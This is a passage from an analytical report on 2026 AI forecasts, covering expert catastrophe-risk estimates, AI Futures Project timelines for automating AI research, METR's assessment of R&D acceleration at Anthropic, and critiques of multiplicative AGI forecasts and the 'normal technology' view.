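
The Economist Intelligence Unit classifies only two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, all democracies, will have become authoritarian by then if progress is rapid.

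The institute asked about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. In the slow world, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. In the rapid world, the figures were $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion, so losses in 2031 would be 52% higher than in the slow world. Many panelists expected deepfakes and personalized messages to drive the increase.

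Reported losses grew about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025. The forecasts imply slower growth than that, about 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid. The panel has often predicted slower change than occurred, so these forecasts may also be too low.

### Why slowing AI might not cut the risk fivefold

The panel's risk estimates are for two kinds of world, one with slow AI progress and one with fast, which may differ in more than the pace of AI. The table therefore doesn't show that a policy of slowing AI would remove four fifths of the risk.

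Alexander uses an election to illustrate the problem. Suppose a bad economy makes a government unpopular, the opposition wins, and the economy stays bad the following year. A forecaster could correctly predict that an opposition victory goes together with a bad economy, even though the victory didn't cause it.

A race between countries or companies could play the same role for AI. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 11% in worlds with an all-out race and 1% in worlds without one, whatever the pace of progress. Suppose also that 90% of worlds with rapid progress have a race, compared with 10% of worlds with slow progress. The risk is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10% with rapid progress and 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2% with slow progress. These match the panel's figures for 2100, but in this example a policy that slowed AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

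The reason for slow progress also matters. Panelists may have pictured a slow world in which the technology was harder to develop than expected and might stay weak for decades. If progress were slow because governments held back a technology that worked, companies could still build the dangerous systems once the restriction ended.

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. The survey is therefore evidence that experts expect a slower pace to reduce risk, but this effect could explain anywhere from a little to most of the gap in the table.

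The panel's forecasts of benefits call for the same caution. In Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, 2026, the median expert expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years after rapid AI progress and 85 after slow progress. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes these gaps as effects of AI progress. By that reasoning, slowing AI would shorten the average American life by a decade, just as speeding it up would raise the risk of catastrophe, but the forecasts don't safely support either inference.

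A better estimate would hold the other conditions fixed and change only the pace. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. Alexander reports that researchers see AI forecasters as a way around this, although when the institute tested AI models about a year ago, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

The institute now publishes risk forecasts by four leading AI models. In September 2026 their median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the human experts' figures. Each model's estimate of the risk by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high if AI capabilities six months later were at the high end of its own forecast. This estimate is also conditional, so it doesn't isolate the effect of speed either.

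### An even chance of a restricted release by 2030

In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's first public release for safety reasons. Experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Panelists who expected an early restriction thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also pointed to enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Others argued that governments have less need to act when companies voluntarily restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but the Forecasting Research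 Institute did not count the suspension because Anthropic had already released the models.

Together with Wave 8, these answers mean that the panel expects governments to intervene long before AGI arrives. It sees a 75% chance of a restriction by the mid-2030s, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Blocking one release is a mild intervention, though, because a company could obey the order and keep using the model in its own research, so progress toward more capable systems might hardly slow. A lasting ban on release could still delay the panel's AGI date, even if a laboratory already had the technology, because the panel's definition requires a system that customers can buy.

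## Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown: the AI Futures Project and METR in 2026

LEAP's experts gave AGI an even chance around the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, which devised the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, now expects AI to be capable of taking over all of AI research in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows it down. The group's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026:

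| Published | Milestone | Date for an even chance | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Jurkovic 2028, Lifland 2030, outside forecasters 2033 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Less speed-up expected from partial automation |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
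| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | New methods and evidence |
| November 2026 | SAR | All authors: likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

An Automated Coder can do all of a company's coding, while a SAR also replaces the people who decide which experiments to run. The November change is therefore larger than it looks. In August, Lifland's date for the Automated Coder, the easier milestone, was January 2030, so his date for the SAR must have moved by at least two years.

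### AI 2027 and the model that replaced it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Its dates are based on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder. A company has a superhuman coder if it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

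Despite the title, neither author thought the milestone had an even chance of arriving by 2027. Both considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, but their medians were later because they also thought the milestone might take much longer.

Their simpler method extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizons. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of working time, or 250 hours. Reaching that would take ten doublings, or 45 months, until the end of 2028. Lifland thought it would need ten years of working time, which would take about 16 doublings, until spring 2031.

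Both also gave a substantial chance, 40% and 45%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In that case Lifland's ten-year horizon would arrive in spring 2028, three years sooner. The doubling times would form a shrinking series that adds up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so even an infinite horizon would arrive by the end of 2028. The date depends more on the shape of the curve than on the horizon required. (These calculations leave out the time needed to make the AI fast and cheap, and any help that AI gives to research along the way.)

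In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. With median settings, the old model gave 2027 or 2028 and the new one gave 2032. The group attributed most of the shift to better modeling of how partly automated research speeds up progress, and less of it to new evidence about AI.

The old model's forecast was too early partly because of a programming error, which moved the median about nine months earlier. For example, if AI made progress 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once the superhuman coder arrived, Lifland and Jurkovic intended the multiplier to be 1.87 at the halfway point, but their code produced 3.06. Lifland had partly allowed for such mistakes by giving 2030 as his own date when the model's output was December 2028.

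### How the model works

The AI Futures Project uses effective compute as its single measure of capability, with $C$ for training compute and $S$ for software efficiency:

$$E = C \times S$$

As $E$ grows, AI gets better at AI research, which raises $S$, and a higher $S$ raises $E$ again. The model simulates this loop many times with different settings to produce a range of dates. Only some of the settings come from data, and the authors describe the rest as intuitive guesses.

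The first of the simulation's three stages is the automation of coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. The group originally modeled this stage by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and guessing which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with the SAR, an AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, and the simulation continues toward superintelligence.

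A shortage of compute can slow the loop, because a company with unlimited coding labor would still need chips to run its experiments. A government could therefore slow the whole loop by cutting research compute. The loop can also slow because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on two quantities. Let $m$ be the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles once, and let $\beta$ be the number of times research effort must then double to keep software improving at the same pace. If nothing else changes, each doubling of software efficiency takes $2^{\beta - m}$ times as long as the one before.

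If $\beta$ is 1 and $m$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits. If $m$ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% more time than the last. A small difference in $m$, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether the model predicts an intelligence explosion or a gradual slowdown. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

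METR tested whether the dates depended on the model's complexity. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) uses a stripped-down version of the model and gets similar results. The date still depends on how fast algorithms are improving and how much real research AI can automate at a given level of effective compute, and simplifying the model doesn't resolve the uncertainty about either.

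### Why the dates moved earlier in April and August

By spring 2026, AI was improving at coding faster than the group had expected. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), newly tested models continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast for an Automated Coder about six months earlier.

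In August Lifland and colleagues reduced their reliance on time horizons. They added one method based on AI companies' revenue and another, their favorite, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simple version of the uplift method, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. If $U_0$ is today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives and $d$ is the doubling time, the wait is

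$$t = d \times \log_2\frac{U_{AC} - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's forecast is his estimate of today's uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. An earlier METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives a forecast of September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 gives spring 2030.

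Forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made the authors somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the settings for all three methods. Lifland also remained far less certain than Kokotajlo. He gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, while Kokotajlo gave the same chance that it would arrive after April 2030.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

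METR got much better evidence that autumn. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. The team saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to test those models itself.

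METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. When METR varied its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

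Most of the team concluded from the full evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now run far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

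Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but other researchers could at least have proposed their own interpretations.

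Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than 2. In a private version of its report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both organizations used the same data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

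### Why doubling the pace takes far more than double the labor

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies an enormous speed-up for the researchers, even though it may sound like a modest effect for AI that writes most of a company's code. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument starts from the definition of effective compute. Because $E$ is training compute times software efficiency, its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates, $g_C + g_S$, measured on a logarithmic scale. If training compute keeps growing as before, software has to supply all the extra progress. Let $x$ be the factor by which software progress must speed up for overall progress to double:

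$$g_C + x\,g_S = 2\,(g_C + g_S) \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 2 + \frac{g_C}{g_S}$$

$x$ would be 3 if compute and software had contributed equally, and 2.5 if compute had contributed half as much as software. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold annual growth in training compute and tenfold growth in software efficiency give 2.7.

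The next step goes from software progress to labor. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so faster researchers alone don't produce proportionally faster progress. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labor $L$ and experiment compute $K$ matter equally:

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{1/2} K^{1/2}$$

If $K$ stays on its old path, doubling the rate requires four times the labor and tripling it requires nine times, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

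Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was enough to offset this. A company that moves twice as fast uses up easy ideas faster, while its human staff grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may be about 10x.

A tenfold speed-up is worth more than ten times as many employees, because large teams lose time to coordination. Cotra compares the speed-up to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly defines "serial labor acceleration". A company has a fourfold acceleration if having AI is as valuable to it as having its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour without AI. The post responded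 to Anthropic's claim of a fourfold gain from its Mythos model and called a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. If Cotra is right, either that judgment was wrong or AI's usefulness rose very quickly over the following months.

The required labor speed-up depends heavily on the estimated pace of progress. With Epoch AI's growth rates, and before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a pace 1.4 times the old one for all developers requires a labor speed-up of only 2.8 times. METR's wider range, from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, gives about 2.3 to 19 times. Labor's share of software progress also matters. If it were 30% instead of half, speeding up software progress 2.7 times would take 27 times the labor. If experiment compute grew faster than before, a smaller labor speed-up from AI would explain the same pace.

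Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report being about 12 times faster with the company's internal models, close to the 10 in her calculation. This is weak support, because the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In its own survey, METR (2026) separated the speed of work from its value, because people with AI take on extra tasks they would otherwise not have thought worth doing. Someone may finish such tasks 12 times faster without doing anything close to 12 times as much useful research.

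### The November forecast

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected the SAR in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

The AI Futures Project inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If the overall pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone gives about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. The acceleration came about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, the scenario whose dates the group had spent 2025 moving away from.

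The authors then estimated the date of the SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported labor uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff reports are accurate |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps rising |
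| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress stays at its recent pace |
| Toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 | Software improvements alone can produce runaway progress |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 | Automation keeps speeding up research |

Most of the difference between the straight line for research taste and the filtered model comes from feedback. The straight line keeps progress at its recent pace, while the filtered model includes the further speedup that should come from AI getting better at research. The filtered model also usually starts from a higher level of skill, with AI in September 2026 matching the taste of a median researcher. Together these assumptions bring the date forward by five to seven months.

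In the method that uses the capabilities index, the date depends on how much AI was already helping a year ago. If the staff's reports are accurate, AI was already contributing then, and the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI was contributing almost nothing, the whole speed-up happened within the past year, and extending that steeper rise gives July 2027. The latest date in the table, mid-2028, is also based on self-reports. The authors suspect that staff overstate their gains, which would make that date too early, but also that growth will be faster than the steady exponential they assumed, which would make it too late.

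The filtered model deserves less trust than its level of detail might lead readers to think. The authors discarded every simulation that did not match METR's finding, which left fewer than 4% of them even with Kokotajlo's settings. This filtering is sound if the model is basically right and only the settings were off. But so few matches may mean that the model itself is wrong, which would make the remaining simulations a poor guide to the future. When the authors also required AI's effect in May 2026 to have been 1.2, the forecast dates moved later. They looked for the source of the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

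Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if a software-only intelligence explosion is possible, and the authors infer a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 from that. The model isn't evidence that such an explosion is possible, because that is its most important assumption.

The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on what happened at Anthropic over the past year and will all be wrong if that year was unusual.

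### Reasons to doubt a date of 2027

METR's own assessment contains evidence against an early SAR. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions might come soon.

That is compatible with a doubled pace, because researchers who still supply the ideas can work much faster when AI sets up and runs their experiments. It fits less well with the filtered model, in which AI usually matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. One might expect AI with that much taste to contribute more on its own by now. A SAR would have to match the best researcher rather than the median one.

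The trend at Anthropic is also open to doubt, because the company's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow and a return to a normal pace could look like an acceleration. Its benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. The size of the acceleration depends, too, on when the faster period is assumed to begin. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April, it calculated an acceleration of 1.86 if that period started with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 if it started with Opus 4.6, the next version.

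Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out a one-time jump at Mythos, because they continue the faster trend. He concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump and an otherwise unchanged trend, which would be a poor basis for extrapolation. METR also thought the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

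Progress can accelerate for a long time without AI doing the research. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models' scores started higher and then rose two to three times as fast as other models' scores. Reasoning models can't easily explain the acceleration that METR measured, since the first of them appeared in 2024, well before it began. But they show that a new training method can raise the pace for years. If Anthropic found another such method in late 2025, it would still be reasonable to extend the recent trend for a while, but not to expect it to steepen as AI takes over more research.

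It is also unclear how well the findings apply to work without clear answers. Lorica (2026) makes this point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* but still considers METR's central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion.

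Other forecasters have given later dates, some of them before METR's assessment. METR's simplified model had put 99% automation of AI research around 2032. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a slightly less than 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Its author's previous estimate was 15%, and the author calls these guesses unstable. According to Mowshowitz, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's figures are well above that, so some of the later dates may rest on assumptions that no longer hold.

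### What the forecasts exclude

The AI Futures Project has changed the conditions on its forecasts as well as the dates. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic excluded catastrophes, supply disruptions and deliberate slowdowns. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their dates assumed AI development "going as fast as is technically feasible". Taken literally, this also excludes ordinary delays, such as a company holding back a model for more safety tests.

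The November condition covers only slowdowns that are both substantial and deliberate. A stock market crash or a war that cut off the supply of chips would not be a deliberate slowdown, so the forecast of a SAR in 2027 should already allow for such shocks. The simple extrapolations don't include them, so any allowance for them depends on the authors' judgment.

With dates this close, governments have little time to intervene effectively. Suppose that without a slowdown, the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50%, the middle of the authors' range, and that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown early enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The possibility of a slowdown lowers the forecast by 10 percentage points, while the authors' range is 30 points wide. For a milestone in 2030 or later, governments would have more time to act, so the chance of a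 slowdown would matter more.

The companies could act sooner than governments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, citing AI's growing role in building its successors. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

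## A forecast that multiplied in regulation, war and recession, and how political forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project leaves out deliberate slowdowns when it forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) instead assigned separate probabilities to regulation, war, pandemic and depression, and multiplied them into its forecast.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI and a co-author wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. The contest defined AGI roughly as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper calls this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from easier milestones, such as an AI that beats people at everything but costs too much to use widely. Sanders thought the odds of AGI in a looser sense by 2043 were "much, much higher".

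### Ten conditions and their product

The paper lists ten conditions that must all hold by 2043:

| Condition | Kind | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | Technical | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | Technical | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | Technical | 16% |
| Industry builds cheap, good robots at scale | Industrial | 60% |
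| Production of chips and power grows massively | Industrial | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | Disruption | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | Disruption | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | Disruption | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail progress | Disruption | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | Disruption | 95% |

A derailment is an event that pushes transformative AGI past 2043, so most wars and recessions wouldn't count. For war, the authors put the chance of a severe conflict at 40% and the chance that it would cause a long enough delay at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% risk of derailment, so the table shows a 70% chance of avoiding it. For depression, they started from a risk of about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and assumed that about half of depressions would cause a long enough delay.

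The two groups of conditions multiply to very different numbers:

$$0.60 \times 0.40 \times 0.16 \times 0.60 \times 0.46 \approx 0.011$$

$$0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.70 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.38$$

Multiplied together, the forecast's conditions give a 0.4% chance of transformative AI. If the authors had been certain that nothing would disrupt AI development, their answer would have risen only to about 1%. Business as usual hardly matters to this forecast because the technical and industrial conditions already make the chance very low.

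Disruption lowers the forecast much more if the technology looks easy. If each of the first five conditions has a 95% chance, they multiply to 77%, and the same five disruption terms reduce the total to 29%. That is a drop of 48 percentage points, compared with less than one before. Even if the technology were certain to work, the total could not exceed 38%.

Someone that confident about the technology probably also expects AGI well before 2043, which leaves less time for a war to start first and more time to recover from one before the deadline. The paper therefore advises readers who expect AGI within five to ten years to lower the risk of derailment "substantially". If the 62% risk were spread evenly over the twenty years, the chance of avoiding derailment would be 61% over ten years, 78% over five and 95% over one. An even spread is too simple for regulation, though, because governments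 have more reason to act as AI becomes more powerful.

### The objection to multiplying

Critics of the paper called its method an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", which means splitting an event into so many steps that it looks unlikely. Ten steps with a 90% chance each give a combined chance of 35%, and twenty give 12%. The steps also tend to succeed together, because an advance that produces better algorithms might also cut running costs and make robots easier to control.

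The authors replied that correlation is no problem as long as each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, because the chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Their 46% for chips and power assumes that the four conditions above it hold, and they say it would otherwise have been much lower. They also applied the method to 2100 and got 41%, so multiplying ten probabilities doesn't always produce a tiny number. Sanders made a rough guess of 3% for 2053, reasoning that ten more years would give companies time to build factories, collect training data and recover from setbacks.

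The reply is right about the arithmetic, but it is hard to imagine a world in which the earlier conditions hold and then estimate the probability of the next one. The paper's estimate for war, for instance, focuses on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If chip production had already grown massively, Taiwan might matter much less. The authors conceded that today's distribution of factories may have influenced their estimate too much.

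Some of the conditions can also substitute for each other, which is a harder problem. Suppose AI must become 1,000 times cheaper to run, and that hardware and software will each bring a 10-fold or a 100-fold saving, with even odds. The chance of reaching the target is 75%, because only one of them has to bring a 100-fold saving. Requiring both to do so would put the chance at 25%. The paper avoids this mistake in its cost condition, where it combines hardware and software. It still treats good robots as a separate condition, although a more capable AI could get by with worse robots.

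The paper also has no terms for shocks that would speed AI up, such as a race between governments or an investment boom. One critic proposed adding three such events, each with a 5% chance of putting transformative AGI on track when it otherwise wouldn't be. That raises the paper's forecast from 0.4% to more than 14%, and even a 1% chance for each raises it to about 3%. The authors agreed that including these events was reasonable and would make the forecast much higher. Of all the objections, this one matters most for business as usual, because the paper counts the chance that a war would destroy chip factories but not the chance that it would lead a government to spend without limit on AI.

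### The technical conditions in 2026

The 60% chance that researchers will have suitable algorithms by 2043 now looks too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof doesn't show that the same methods can learn every job, but it makes a 40% chance that researchers will still lack suitable algorithms hard to believe.

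It is weaker evidence about how fast AI can learn from the physical and social world. Sanders's main example was self-driving cars, which have taken longer to learn to drive than teenagers do because feedback from real roads is slow and expensive, whereas a computer can check a proof without waiting for anything to happen. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists complex real-world tasks among the remaining gaps, and describes attempts to measure this gap by having AI managers run a real café and shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

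The 16% for cost was the lowest number in the table and the most speculative. It rests on the assumption that matching the work of the human brain's connections takes an enormous amount of computation. The authors estimated that cutting that amount by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%, which would raise the total to between 0.65% and 0.9%. GPT-4 could already write text for far less than $25 an hour in 2023, so the remaining uncertainty is about the price of an AI that can do everything else.

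Chip production has also grown faster than the paper assumed. It described growth of about 50% a year at Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, as "blistering". Epoch AI reports much faster growth in training compute, fivefold a year, although that figure covers the largest training runs and not the whole industry. Power for data centers is growing more slowly. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the grid power they used rose 22% in 2025, and that makers of large turbines had sold out their production through 2027.

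The authors pointed out that many people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet hardly any company hires them to. If today's robots aren't worth using even with human intelligence at that price, better AI alone may not make them worth using either.

Raising the probability for algorithms to 95% and for cost to 80%, with the others unchanged, gives a forecast of about 8% before accounting for disruptions and 3% after. A reader who accepts what 2026 has shown about software could therefore still doubt that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043, but would have to base that doubt on robots, factories and learning from experience.

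### Slow adoption without any new policy

The 2023 paper is about when AI could do nearly all valuable work, but adoption can lag far behind capability even if no government intervenes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of this view. They reject treating AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species, and they count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal.

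Narayanan divides the process into four stages in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which have the same title as the essay. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as a code editor. Early adopters use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts, for example by moving to software tailored to each person. A better model speeds up the first stage directly, but a hospital that wants to use it still has to retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

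The thesis that AI is a normal technology doesn't depend on AI being weak. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone drawn to their view by disappointment with GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. By the same logic, the impressive models of 2026 don't refute the thesis.

In the latest version of the argument, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede a good deal about how powerful AI may become. Their November 2026 piece, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization called the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than capabilities do. They value existing institutions as a source of stability but want serious reforms to them, and they want society's ability to withstand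 harm to become central to managing AI's risks.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considers the framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Even then, he argues, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The AI Futures Project forecasts such a discontinuity, and slow adoption would do little to delay it, because a company that builds an AI researcher can run it on its own computers without waiting for hospitals, courts or customers to change. The normal-technology view is therefore a good reason to expect later dates for mass automation and the dangers that come from widespread use, but a weaker reason to expect later dates for AI that runs AI research or for a loss of control that begins inside a laboratory.

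### How past scenarios were graded

Slow adoption is part of business as usual. A forecaster has to predict politics to estimate whether a law or a war will end business as usual, and the people best known for predicting AI have been worse at predicting politics than AI.

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story of how each year from 2022 to 2026 might go. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the first three years. By its yearly tallies, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right and 7 were wrong. One of the nine predictions for 2022 was wrong, compared with five of the sixteen for 2024. The grader, who spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, had the impression that specific technical claims did better than claims about society.

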